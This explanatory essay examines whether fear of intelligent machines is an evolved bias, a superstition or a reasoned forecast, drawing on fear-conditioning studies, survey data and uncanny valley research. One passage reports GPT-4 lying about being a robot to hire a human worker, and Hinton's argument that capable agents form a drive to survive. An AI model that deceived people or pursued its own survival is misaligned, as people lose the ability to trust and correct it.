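# Is the fear of intelligent machines a bias, a superstition or a reasonable forecast?

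## The question and the three claims inside it

Fear of intelligent machines is the fear or sense of threat that people feel toward artificial intelligence (AI) systems and robots that they believe can think or decide for themselves. Stories about artificial servants that escape control are much older than computers. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) traces the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water, back at least to the Greek satirist Lucian in the second century. In the past decade, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and some researchers inside AI companies have warned about real machines. Critics answer that these people are clever but misled, and that their fear comes from the human mind.

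*Irrational AI-nxiety*, a 2017 Quillette essay by a psychologist, is a plain early statement of this reply. Hawking had said he feared that AI might replace humans altogether, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had called AI an existential risk. The essay argued that very smart people can be very wrong, and that "their paranoia is a form of cognitive bias owed to our evolved psychology".

The author argues that before there were courts or states, strangers were often dangerous. Anyone who came across an abandoned campsite or an unfamiliar tool had reason to worry, and more reason if there were many tracks or the tool was a well-made weapon. Natural selection would have favoured people who grew wary at small signs of unknown minds, and warier the more capable those minds seemed. On this account, a very capable machine triggers the same wariness. As evidence, the author cites aliens and ghosts,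 which people assume to be hostile without much reason. This support is weak because the essay reports no experiments on the point, and the popularity of hostile aliens in films may explain the assumption as well as prehistoric danger does.

Other critics argue that people make a different mistake, crediting machines with human motives. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an extract published as Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, warned against confusing a circuit in one primate's brain with the nature of intelligence. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* speculates that if humans had evolved from a creature like the orangutan or the elephant, they might see less of a link between intelligence and dominance. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), which also appeared as Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent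 AIs?*, that because humans are products of a brutal selection process, they may "project our own Darwinian demons" onto AI. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* made a similar argument about tales of machines that scheme to survive, which "say more about us than they do about language models".

Alarm at strangers and a habit of projection are different mechanisms, and an experiment could find one without the other. But the essays end with much the same advice, which is to worry less about a machine takeover.

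### Origin, track record and warrant

Psychology alone does not justify that advice. The critics' full reply combines three claims, about where the fear comes from, how earlier fears of technology turned out, and whether the fear of AI is justified. Each needs its own kind of evidence, and each could be true while the others are false.

The origin claim says that evolution, learning or both produce the fear. Besides the evolved alarm and the projection, *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) suggests that people sort the world into objects, which move only when something touches them, and agents, which move by themselves. People are astonished when a ball starts rolling on its own, but not when a person gets up and walks to the refrigerator. A robot fits partly into both categories. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the Robots Taking Over?*, attribute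 the fear to learning and blame films such as *I, Robot* and sensational news coverage. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the prospect of destruction by AI a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025), in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, also points to commercial motives, saying that some companies want regulation that burdens their competitors and some founders use the supposed danger of their product to interest investors. These accounts are compatible, since an inherited readiness to fear would make people more responsive to a frightening film or press release.

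The track-record claim is historical. TechCentral.ie's 2026 column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* lists past fears of grey goo (self-replicating nanomachines that consume the living world) and genetically modified "Frankenfoods", along with 1940s newspapers that called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists larger fears, including nuclear war, overpopulation and the exhaustion of raw materials, and observes that civilization is still here. But the columnist grants that worry about jobs is reasonable and that alarms from AI's own architects are new. The Palladium essay allows that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately from the trend.

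The last claim, the warrant claim, is that the evidence about AI does not support this much fear of it. This depends on facts about machines and the people who build them. The 2017 essay did offer an argument of this kind, that aggression is an elaborate adaptation that does not automatically come with intelligence, and that humans will shape AI to serve them as they shaped dogs. That argument could be right or badly wrong whether or not people inherited a fear of strangers from prehistoric life.

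Boudry suspects that the fear involves projection, but he also addresses the warrant question without mentioning frightened people. In his 2026 Quillette essay he asks whether AI systems would evolve selfish traits, using a distinction from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. In a "breeder" scenario, humans choose what counts as success and control which systems get copied. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in open environments with nobody in charge. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich think AI development has so far been closer to domestication, but they accept that superintelligent systems could pose a grave danger if they reproduced without supervision.

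The fear of snakes shows why the origin claim cannot settle the warrant claim. Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, list snakes among the signs of danger that trigger a human system for self-protection. If a walker jumps back from a curved shape in the grass, her fear is almost certainly groundless in Ireland, which has no native snakes, but it may save her life in Australia, where many snakes are venomous. The inherited reflex and its evolutionary history are the same in both countries, so whether she should be afraid depends on the local snakes.

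The 2017 essay gives a similar example. People's palms sweat on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, although they are completely safe there. But palms also sweat at the bare rim of the canyon, where a person can fall. The fear on the walkway is groundless because the glass holds, which an engineer can check but an evolutionary psychologist can't. Comparing AI to the walkway assumes that AI is safe, which is the point in dispute. Learning where a fear comes from might still lower one's confidence in it somewhat, but that takes a further argument.

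Psychology can also explain why people might fear AI too little. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a new kind of nuclear power that is cheap and abundant but has a 10% chance of killing all human life within 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off. Yet comparable claims about AI do not provoke a similar reaction, which he attributes to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it arouses. He expressly leaves aside whether the estimates of doom are reasonable. A February 2026 column in Psychology Today likewise warns that people dismiss as impossible what they cannot imagine. If human psychology can produce both too much fear of AI and too little, it cannot by itself show which mistake people are making.

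### Fear, aversion, bias, superstition and forecast

Fear is an emotional response to something a person takes to be dangerous. Aversion is dislike or reluctance, and a person can feel it without perceiving danger. For example, someone may refuse to let a program mark her essay even though she thinks the program is harmless. Writers on this subject often treat the two words as interchangeable.

A bias is a tendency to err in one direction. It is a pattern across many judgements, so a biased judgement can still be correct. A weather forecaster who always overstates the chance of rain will seem accurate on wet days. To show that someone is biased, you therefore need a set of cases in which the truth is known, and nobody has one for superintelligent machines. The critics have to use other cases (aliens, ghosts, older technologies) and argue that they are similar enough.

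A superstition is a belief in a danger or a causal link that someone holds without adequate evidence and does not revise when the evidence changes. In *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, Johnson (2026) comes close to calling the fear a superstition when he likens AI doomsayers to religious prophets who foretell destruction and promise salvation. The comparison may be accurate, but it concerns the form of the story, and a story of that form can have good or bad evidence behind it.

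A forecast is a claim about the future that is specific enough to check against what happens. Wiggins reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is a forecast because it has an event, a period and a probability. Sceptics make forecasts too. The 2017 essay called human-like AI unlikely "in the next few decades", and the TechCentral.ie columnist predicts that in 30 years someone will be writing about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. The columnist's prediction is a poor test of whether the danger is real, because such a column could appear whether the danger was imaginary or people took the warnings seriously and averted it.

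The same sentence can be a superstition when one person says it and a forecast when another does. "AI will probably destroy us" is a superstition if the speaker picked it up from a film and would believe it regardless of the evidence. It is a forecast, though perhaps a bad one, if she can give a date and her reasons, and can describe what would change her mind.

### Four objects of fear

It also matters what people are afraid of, because surveys and essays treat at least four different fears as one. Hilliard and colleagues group several worries under the phrase "robots taking over": job losses, hiring software that discriminates, systems whose goals diverge from human values, and extinction. They then cite estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, 0.38% from superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) and 3% from AI experts, and conclude that the threat of a complete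 takeover is low. Even if those estimates are right, they give a clerk who expects software to replace her no reason to worry less.

One is humanlike appearance. A face or a way of moving that is almost human can make people uneasy even when the robot makes no decisions. This unease has little to do with chatbots, which have no faces, although Hilliard and colleagues note that some laypeople treat AI and robots as the same thing.

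Another fear is of machines that act on their own. As an essay in Quanta Magazine puts it, "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire." Its main example is a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which the language model GPT-4 hired a human worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep robots out, and lied about being a robot. The model did produce the lie itself, but according to the essay, the transcripts show that researchers had told it to hire someone, supplied the account and a false name, and stepped in when it lost track of what it was doing.

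Researchers disagree about what such episodes imply. Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will work out that it must survive to reach its goals. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that a person who goes to fetch coffee does not first try to accumulate all the world's resources, and that people see a survival instinct in chatbots because chatbots use language. People do not see the same instinct in video generators. But Mitchell added that systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm even if they were only playing a role. Her caution weakens the essay's reassurance because it means a machine can be dangerous without wanting anything.

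Loss of work or status is a third object of fear, and it may rest on a different part of human psychology. Lim and colleagues separate the self-protection motive, which responds to signs of physical danger, from the status motive, which responds to rivals and other people's accomplishments. If they are right, explaining why people fear a strange mind does not explain why they fear losing work or status. The last object is catastrophe, including human extinction. Hawking and Hubinger warned of this, and the critics mostly target it, though much of the psychology they use concerns strange or self-willed agents.

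### How common the fear is

The best recent measure for the United States is Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. It asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel overall, and 52% chose "more concerned than excited", 37% "equally concerned and excited", and 9% "more excited than concerned".

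The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in each survey since. Generative AI had just reached the public, and people had new things to see, read and try. An evolved disposition may have shaped how they reacted, but it cannot fully explain the rise, because human nature did not change in those eight months.

Pew's question measures fear imprecisely, because concern is milder than fear and "daily life" doesn't specify what people are concerned about. A parent worried about homework and a researcher worried about extinction would give the same answer. More specific questions produce very different figures. In the same Pew survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, found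 that 58% expected a negative effect on employment, but only 29% were worried about losing their own job or hours (another 30% were not working).

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Many of those who think extinction is likely don't seem to fear it much.

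## How natural selection can shape a fear

A fear can be both evolved and learned, because natural selection can also act on learning. It can give an animal a fear that is present at birth, or a readiness to learn some fears after very little experience and others only slowly. An animal with that readiness still has to learn the fear, and may never do so if it grows up somewhere safe. Evolution would still explain why so many members of its species end up afraid of the same things.

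### Preparedness and the fear module

The psychologist Martin Seligman applied this idea to human phobias in 1971 and called the readiness to learn certain fears "preparedness". He proposed that ancestors who quickly learned to fear snakes had an advantage over those who learned slowly, and that modern people inherited the quick learning. This would explain why fears of snakes, spiders and heights are common, while fears of hammers, knives and electrical outlets are not. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, note that people may be at least as likely to have a bad experience with a knife or an outlet.

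Much of the human evidence comes from the Swedish psychologist Arne Ohman and his colleagues. They showed volunteers photographs of snakes and spiders, or of flowers and mushrooms, paired some of them with electric shocks, and measured how much the volunteers' skin sweated. Volunteers learned to react to both kinds of picture, but the reaction to snakes lasted after the shocks stopped, while the reaction to flowers soon faded. Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) treat this persistence, more than any difference in learning speed, as the critical evidence for preparedness.

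Cook and Mineka saw several weaknesses in these experiments. Some researchers had failed to reproduce the effect. Sweating may be a sign of attention rather than fear. Every adult volunteer had also already heard a good deal about snakes.

In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Ohman and Mineka (2001) made preparedness part of a larger theory. They proposed that mammals have a fear module, a partly independent system for dealing with sudden threats to life. The module is selective, reacting most readily to things that endangered mammals in the evolutionary past. It is automatic, so it can start before a person is aware of having seen anything. It is also encapsulated, meaning that conscious thought can do little to stop it, which would explain why people's palms sweat on the Grand Canyon's glass walkway. It has its own brain circuit, built around the amygdala, a structure in the temporal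 lobe.

Ohman and Mineka compare these four features to the signs of a disease, where no single sign is enough for a diagnosis. For example, long practice can also make a reaction automatic. On their theory, people can learn to fear any object, including modern dangers, but a fear of something with no evolutionary history is harder to learn or easier to lose.

In three studies, raters scored patients' phobias from 1 to 5 by how dangerous the feared thing would have been to people before modern technology. The studies covered 69 patients in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland, and most of the phobias scored 4 or 5. A Dutch team that asked students and biologists to rate the survival relevance of a list of items came to somewhat different conclusions. Such ratings are arguably weak evidence in either direction, because a rater who knows that people fear a thing can easily imagine a prehistoric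 danger to go with it.

### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Monkeys raised in a laboratory allow a cleaner test, because experimenters can be sure they have never met a snake. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes a 1984 study by Mineka and colleagues in which six young monkeys with no fear of snakes watched their parents react to snakes. Five of the six became afraid. The result did not show whether monkeys learn to fear snakes more easily than, say, flowers. Monkeys do not panic at flowers, so nobody could run the same test with them.

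Cook and Mineka solved this with video editing. They filmed two monkeys reacting in terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snake in the picture. On one set of tapes the monkey seemed terrified of a smaller toy snake, and on the other it seemed exactly as terrified of silk flowers.

Twenty-two laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys watched one set or the other in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after, the experimenters placed food behind an open box and timed how long each monkey took to reach over the box's contents for the food. They also counted signs of disturbance, such as grimacing and clutching the cage. Neither group was afraid at the start. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes took significantly longer to reach over toy snakes than over wooden blocks, and they showed more disturbance. The other group reached over the flowers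 as readily as before.

In a further experiment, 20 monkeys watched tapes of a monkey with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. In half the tapes, the monkey panicked at the crocodile and stayed calm with the rabbit, and in the other half it did the reverse. Observers of the crocodile panic came to fear the crocodile, but observers of the rabbit panic feared neither toy. Observers therefore had to see a monkey panic at the reptile to become afraid of it, and seeing a monkey panic at something else was not enough.

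The monkeys' difficulty in learning about flowers was specific to fear. In a companion experiment, Cook and Mineka found that monkeys learned about as fast when flowers signalled a food reward as when toy snakes did.

The groups were small, and the last fear test came only two to five days after the final tapes, although earlier experiments had found that snake fear lasted at least three months. Cook and Mineka could not tell which feature of a toy snake mattered. The toys did not move, smell or feel slimy, and the observers may have learned to fear the crocodile only because it looks somewhat like a snake. Every frightened performance on the tapes began as a response to a snake, so if monkeys react to snakes in a distinctive way, the flower tapes may have looked odd to the observers. But past experience cannot explain the difference, because the observers had never encountered any of these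 animals or flowers.

### What infants fear

The monkeys had to learn their fear, and human infants may have to as well. In *Fear in Infancy*, LoBue and Adolph (2019) dispute the traditional view that snakes, spiders, heights and strangers are infants' first fears. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as fear. According to Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution*, LoBue and Adolph want researchers to call a response fear only if it includes a negative emotional reaction and at least one other sign, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat. The response should also grow as the threat grows. By this standard, a baby who only stares at a snake does not count as afraid of it.

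The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren’t Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* describes experiments in which infants as young as seven months watched a snake and a harmless animal, such as an elephant, on two screens while a voice spoke fearfully or happily. The infants looked longer at the snake when the voice was fearful, but showed no fear themselves. In another study, three-year-olds picked out snakes among nine photographs faster than they picked out flowers, frogs or caterpillars. Children who were not afraid of snakes found them as fast as children who were.

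*Itsy Bitsy Spider…* also reports that infants' pupils widened when they saw spiders and snakes. This is evidence of early arousal, though pupils also widen for reasons other than fear. The criticism therefore leaves evidence for fast detection and a readiness to connect snakes with something bad, which is close to what Seligman proposed.

The fear of heights, by contrast, develops with experience of moving around. According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, infants go through a period after they start to crawl when they would plunge off a bed or a staircase if nobody stopped them. Natural selection may well have favoured this fear, which protects nearly everyone who has it, yet it is absent when the danger first arises.

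The dispute over strangers matters for AI because the 2017 Quillette essay traced the fear of machines to an evolved wariness of unknown people. If LoBue and Adolph are right, that explanation must also include a role for learning.

Some other primates may be closer to the traditional picture of an innate fear of snakes. *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, a study of marmosets, calls their fear of snakes innate and cites reports of captive-bred monkeys that feared real and fake snakes without having encountered a snake before. Rhesus monkeys in Cook and Mineka's laboratory mostly did not show this fear. The species may differ, or the researchers may have used different standards for fear.

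### Experience, example and instruction

People can acquire a fear by getting hurt, by watching someone else or by hearing that a thing is dangerous. Direct experience is the riskiest way to learn, because the first bite from a venomous snake may be fatal. An animal that learns from others' reactions avoids that risk, but it can also pick up unfounded fears.

Animals can also learn calm by watching others. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* describes an experiment in which Mineka and Cook first let monkeys watch another monkey behave calmly around snakes. When these monkeys later saw a frightened monkey, they acquired less fear than usual or none. So even when an animal has inherited a readiness to fear something, what it sees first can determine whether it becomes afraid.

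Instruction is harder to study, because researchers usually have to rely on what people remember. In *Fear inoculation among snake experts*, participants taught to fear animals scored higher on fear of snakes than participants who had learned not to fear animals or had been taught neither. People with more snake encounters were less afraid, but this is a correlation, and people who are unafraid of snakes are more likely to go looking for them.

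*From words to worries* compares parents and young children in the United States and Hong Kong. Parents in both places gave snakes the highest fear scores and turtles the lowest. American children gave a similar order, with 3.71 for snakes and 1.96 for turtles. Hong Kong children gave snakes 2.82 and turtles 3.00, even though their parents were more afraid of snakes than American parents were. If those children come to share their parents' view, they will have learned at least part of it, which a survey of adults alone would not have shown.

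### The smoke-detector principle

Preparedness concerns which fears an animal learns easily. The evolutionary psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses smoke detectors to explain how readily the animal should take alarm once it has learned a fear. People tolerate a detector that goes off over burnt toast because one that missed a real fire would be far worse.

Suppose an impala hears a noise behind a bush. If it runs, it uses energy and misses some grazing, a loss of C. If it stays, it loses nothing if the noise is harmless, but a much larger amount, L, if there is a lion. For simplicity, we assume that an impala that runs always escapes.

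| | Lion | No lion |
|---|---|---|
| Run | C | C |
| Stay | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the noise comes from a lion. Running means a loss of C whether or not there is a lion, while staying means an average loss of pL. Running is therefore better when pL > C, or p > C/L.

If C is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1%. Imagine 100 noises that each have exactly a 1% chance of being a lion. Running from all of them costs 100, and staying for all of them costs one loss of 100 on average, so the impala breaks even although 99 of its 100 alarms are false. With noises that have a 2% chance, running still costs 100 but staying costs 200. Running is now clearly better, and 98 of the 100 alarms are still false. (Across all alarms the false share will be lower than 99%, because some noises are much more likely to be lions.)

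Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* gives a more extreme example, in which fleeing burns 300 kilocalories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 300,000. Fleeing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above one in a thousand, and at that threshold 999 of every 1,000 flights are unnecessary. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his own calculations.

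In this rule, L is the harm that the response prevents, not all the harm that the danger could do. If running saved the impala only half the time, the threshold would double to 2%. An alarm that leads to no useful action isn't worth raising, however terrible the danger.

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, reach the same result from the evidence that an animal has in front of it. They use the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Leaving out the payoffs for correct decisions, the animal should respond when

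likelihood ratio > (probability of no danger ÷ probability of danger) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

In their example there are nine sticks for every snake. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18, so a walker should jump back even when what she sees is five times as probable with a stick as with a snake. Since snakes are also rarer than sticks, the chance of a real snake at that point is only about 2%, which is roughly C/L, or 1/50.

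The same formula can favour too little alarm. If missing a snake did no more harm than a false alarm, the threshold would be 9, and the walker should ignore all but strong evidence. Haselton and Nettle therefore expect people to be overcautious about some things and overconfident about others, depending on which mistake did their ancestors more harm. Marks and Nesse (1994), in *Fear and Fitness*, raise the possibility that having too little anxiety can be a disorder.

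### Cautious acts and false beliefs

The derivation shows when the impala should run, but it doesn't require the impala to believe that there is a lion. People buy fire insurance without thinking that their house will probably burn down, and a walker can step back from a curved shape while thinking that it is probably a stick. An accurate estimate of the risk, together with a low threshold for action, gives all the protection that the principle can provide. If the walker also exaggerated the probability of a snake, she would count the harm of a snakebite twice and jump too often.

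Haselton and Nettle avoid this objection through their choice of definition. They define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", so stepping back already counts as believing in the snake. The definition is reasonable in a model of animal behaviour, but it means the mathematics cannot show that natural selection favours false opinions.

Fear may still distort opinion as a side effect. Ohman and Mineka suggest that an active fear module can produce exaggerated expectations of a bad outcome, which keep a person trying to escape. This claim about how the mind works needs its own evidence.

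Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe may reasonably support expensive precautions, if the precautions would work. The smoke-detector principle gives her no reason to call the catastrophe likely, and she can't use it to check whether 1% is the right figure.

*The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour* (Foster and Kokko, 2008) uses a similar inequality to explain why animals act on connections that are usually not there. An animal should respond to one event as if it signalled another when the probability of a real connection, multiplied by the benefit of responding correctly, exceeds what the animal loses by responding. Frequent mistakes are worthwhile if an occasional correct response brings a large enough benefit. Mistakes are most common when the connection is weak to moderate, because strong connections seldom mislead and an animal does better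 to ignore the very weakest ones.

Foster and Kokko's model can also produce responses to events that have no connection with the danger. Suppose that rustling grass means a predator 4% of the time, rustling leaves overhead never do, and an animal that hears both equally often cannot tell them apart. The average risk is then 2%. If C/L is 1%, the animal should flee from both sounds, although fleeing from the leaves is always pointless. If it could tell the sounds apart with little effort, it should stop fleeing from the leaves. Foster and Kokko are explaining behaviour, which counts as "superstition-like" whether or not the animal believes anything. Keeping a groundless belief after seeing good evidence against it involves more than this kind of behaviour.

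### Four tests for an evolved fear of machines

Electronic computers have existed for less than a century, so natural selection has had no time to produce a fear of machines specifically. If part of the fear is evolved, people must be responding to older cues that some machines share, much as the animal in the example runs from leaves because they sound like grass. These cues might include a face that looks slightly wrong, movement without a visible cause, and signs of an unfamiliar mind.

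Lack of control may also cause fear. Participants in *Understanding animal fears* rated snakes as more uncontrollable and unpredictable than spiders, rats or cockroaches, and also feared them most. But they may have judged snakes uncontrollable because they were already afraid.

If young children became wary of such a cue before anyone taught them to, and their reaction met LoBue and Adolph's standard for fear, that would help to show that the cue has an evolved effect. A later start would not rule out an evolved origin, as wariness of heights illustrates. But if children first became uneasy about robots at the age when they start watching robot films, learning would be the simpler explanation.

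The fear should also appear across cultures, including those with very different stories about machines. This is harder to check for AI than for snakes, because the same films and products reach most of the world. If people in Seoul and Chicago share the fear, they might have inherited it or picked it up from the same entertainment. The Hong Kong results are a reason to test children as well as adults.

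People may have learned to fear intelligent machines from stories. Finding a similar fear in other species would get around that problem, since other animals don't know those stories. Researchers can test whether monkeys avoid artificial faces or objects that move by themselves. It is less clear what would count as an animal equivalent of fearing a chatbot.

Finally, people should learn to fear the cue faster than they learn to fear neutral objects, or should lose the fear more slowly. Cook and Mineka's method would be a good way to test this. An experimenter could splice video of the same frightened reaction with footage of a humanoid robot and of an equally unfamiliar kitchen appliance, then check that both work equally well as signals of a reward. The observers would have to be young children, because adults already associate robots with danger. The choice of machine would also matter,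 because a computer with no face and no movement of its own has more in common with other human artifacts than with the animals that people commonly fear. These were separate categories in the 1986 conditioning experiments that PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* summarises.

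## Unease at machines that look almost human

Researchers have extensively studied one cue that machines might share with older dangers, a face that looks slightly wrong. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks almost human and they suddenly find it eerie. He thought they would warm to it again only when they could no longer tell it from a healthy person. On a graph of liking against human likeness, this drop forms a dip, which Mori called the uncanny valley and drew deeper for figures that move. According to *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking*, he also suggested that corpses and zombies would provoke worse reactions than other figures.

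Mori's word for the vertical axis, *shinwakan*, has no exact English equivalent. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* (Diel and MacDorman, 2021) reports that researchers have measured it as familiarity, likability, warmth or the absence of eeriness. The choice of measure matters because people can find something eerie without disliking it. *Persistence of the uncanny valley* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2015) found no significant correlation between eeriness and liking (r = −0.13) in an experiment with live robots, and noted that some people enjoy horror films.

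Diel and MacDorman count more than two-thirds of studies as having found the effect. This is only rough evidence, because a count weighs small and large studies equally, and studies that find nothing are often harder to publish. *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* reports the predicted dip in ratings of liking, friendliness and relaxation, although people rated the androids as more like the robots than like the humans. Other results conflict with Mori's curve. Złotowski and colleagues describe one study in which people preferred toy robots even to humans, and another in which they liked a very realistic android as much as a human. *From robots to chatbots* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that linked the effect to mismatched facial features, distorted movement and synthetic voices, among other things. The unease therefore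 seems to depend heavily on how a particular figure looks, moves and sounds.

### What might cause the unease

One proposal is that people evolved to avoid bodies that look ill or dangerous, and that small flaws in an almost human face look like symptoms. Since people are more likely to catch diseases from closely related species than from distant ones, a flaw should disturb them more in a human face than in a cat's, and not at all in a house. Other species face the same risk, so Carp, Santistevan and colleagues (2022) reason in *Monkey visual attention does not fall into the uncanny valley* that if this explanation is right, macaques, which rely heavily on faces, would probably show the same unease.

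Another possibility is that people become uneasy when they cannot decide whether they are looking at a person or a machine. If so, the faces that are hardest to classify should be the eeriest.

A figure can also be easy to classify and still have features that do not belong together, such as a robot's head with a human voice. If mismatched features cause the unease, people should feel it even when they are sure what the figure is. A related explanation is based on what psychologists call configural processing. People recognise faces as a whole rather than part by part, and with practice they become sensitive to small differences in how the parts are arranged. This explanation implies that people will be most disturbed by flaws in the kinds of thing they have seen most often.

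Beliefs about minds may also contribute to this unease. *Creepiness Creeps In*, by Brink, Gray and Wellman, describes a theory in which a humanlike face makes people think of a humanlike mind, which clashes with what they have learned about machines. On this theory, children should become uneasy only once they have firm ideas about what machines can and cannot do, and animals, which have no such ideas, should not show the effect.

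### Tests with adults

Diel and MacDorman compared nine kinds of explanation in one online experiment. They asked 136 people to rate 50 pictures, which included human faces, cats' faces and the fronts of houses. The experimenters had turned the eyes and mouth upside down in some of the faces, and the doors and windows upside down in some of the houses. The change raised eeriness ratings by 49 points on a 100-point scale for human faces, 31 for cats' faces and 13 for houses.

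Disease avoidance can explain why the humans were eerier than the cats, but not the result for houses, which don't transmit disease. Configural processing explains all three results, because people see more human faces than cat faces, and houses vary more in layout. It correctly predicted eight of the nine differences the experiment tested, while avoidance of threats such as disease predicted seven and confusion about categories predicted three. The one it missed was that people found greebles, invented objects unlike anything familiar, eerier than ordinary humans, cats and houses.

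Diel and MacDorman acknowledge that these totals depend partly on which comparisons they chose. They also left out explanations based on violated expectations, and none of their pictures showed a robot. An upside-down mouth in a photograph may disturb people for reasons that do not apply to an android.

Yam, Gong and Xu (2024), in *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect*, tested the idea of category confusion on robots, using 91 faces that earlier researchers had scored from −100 (extremely mechanical) to +100 (extremely human). One group of volunteers rated how eerie the faces were, and another sorted them into humans and robots. The sorters had most trouble with faces at around +50. The eeriest faces were somewhere between −50 and −25, and the sorters rarely mistook these for humans. These faces also looked less human than Mori's idea of an almost human figure would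 suggest.

Half of the raters saw each face for three seconds, and the other half saw it for 50 milliseconds before a scrambled image replaced it. The average eeriness ratings were 4.59 and 4.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A glance was clearly enough to produce the effect, although with about 20 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two viewing times.

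The speed of this reaction doesn't prove that it is innate. The experimenters limited how long people saw each face, but people could still think about it before they answered. A fast reaction may also be learned through long practice.

Difficulty telling whether a figure is human or robot may still add to the unease. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017) showed 72 people photographs of 60 robots and humans for up to 12 seconds each, and let them press a button to end a viewing early. People showed aversion both to figures that were hard to classify and to figures with unusual features, such as a robot with a mechanical body and a humanlike head, but the unusual features had the larger effect. The hard-to-classify humans wore black contact lenses that covered the whites of their eyes, a look that television shows use for characters who are not human, so some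 viewers may simply have recognised it from horror stories.

### Monkeys looking at monkey faces

Monkeys cannot report that a face is eerie, so researchers track how often they look at real and synthetic monkey faces. In 2009 Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar reported that five long-tailed macaques looked less at realistic synthetic faces than at either real faces or crude synthetic ones. This finding became the main evidence that the uncanny valley is older than the human species.

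Later experiments gave mixed results. Siebert, Taubert and colleagues found an uncanny valley effect in rhesus macaques in *A Naturalistic Dynamic Monkey Head Avatar Elicits Species-Typical Reactions* (2020), but Carp and colleagues largely did not. The studies used different synthetic faces, which may explain the disagreement.

| Experiment | Monkeys | Synthetic faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
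| Steckenfinger and Ghazanfar | 5 long-tailed macaques | The crude face was grey with red pupils, the realistic one was coloured, and neither had hair | Fewest looks at the realistic synthetic face |
| Siebert and colleagues | 8 rhesus macaques | A wireframe, a grey face, a coloured face without fur, and a coloured face with fur | Fewest looks at the grey and furless faces |
| Carp and colleagues | 11 rhesus macaques | Four levels of realism, all with hair and natural colour | Largely no dip |

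In the 2009 experiment, the monkeys may have looked at the crude face because its grey head and red pupils were new to them. That would raise the left-hand side of the curve and make the middle appear to dip, even if the realistic face did not bother the monkeys. Carp and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by giving every face the same kinds of detail. They registered parts of their plan in advance and showed each monkey 80 pictures on each of five days.

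Realism made no significant difference to how often or how long the monkeys looked at the faces as a whole. The monkeys looked less often at the eyes of the most realistic synthetic face, but only when its expression was neutral, and they looked more often at the empty screen around that face. Carp and colleagues consider this minimal evidence of a dip, because they made many comparisons and found no such pattern in how long the monkeys looked.

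Siebert and colleagues found a clearer dip, but it does not match Mori's curve. In a typical two-second video, the monkeys looked about 5.2 times at the real face, 5.1 times at the synthetic face with fur, 4.7 times at the furless face and 4.5 times at the grey one. Mori's curve would put the dip at the face with fur, which was almost real. The monkeys seem instead to have avoided obviously unnatural faces, although they looked at the wireframe as often as at the real face.

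Looking away is also not necessarily a sign of fear, since the same monkeys looked most often at threatening faces. Siebert and colleagues also report signs of physical arousal, which would be better evidence of distress. But they could not compare pupil size between the types of face because of differences in brightness, and they lost the heart recordings of three of the eight monkeys to technical problems.

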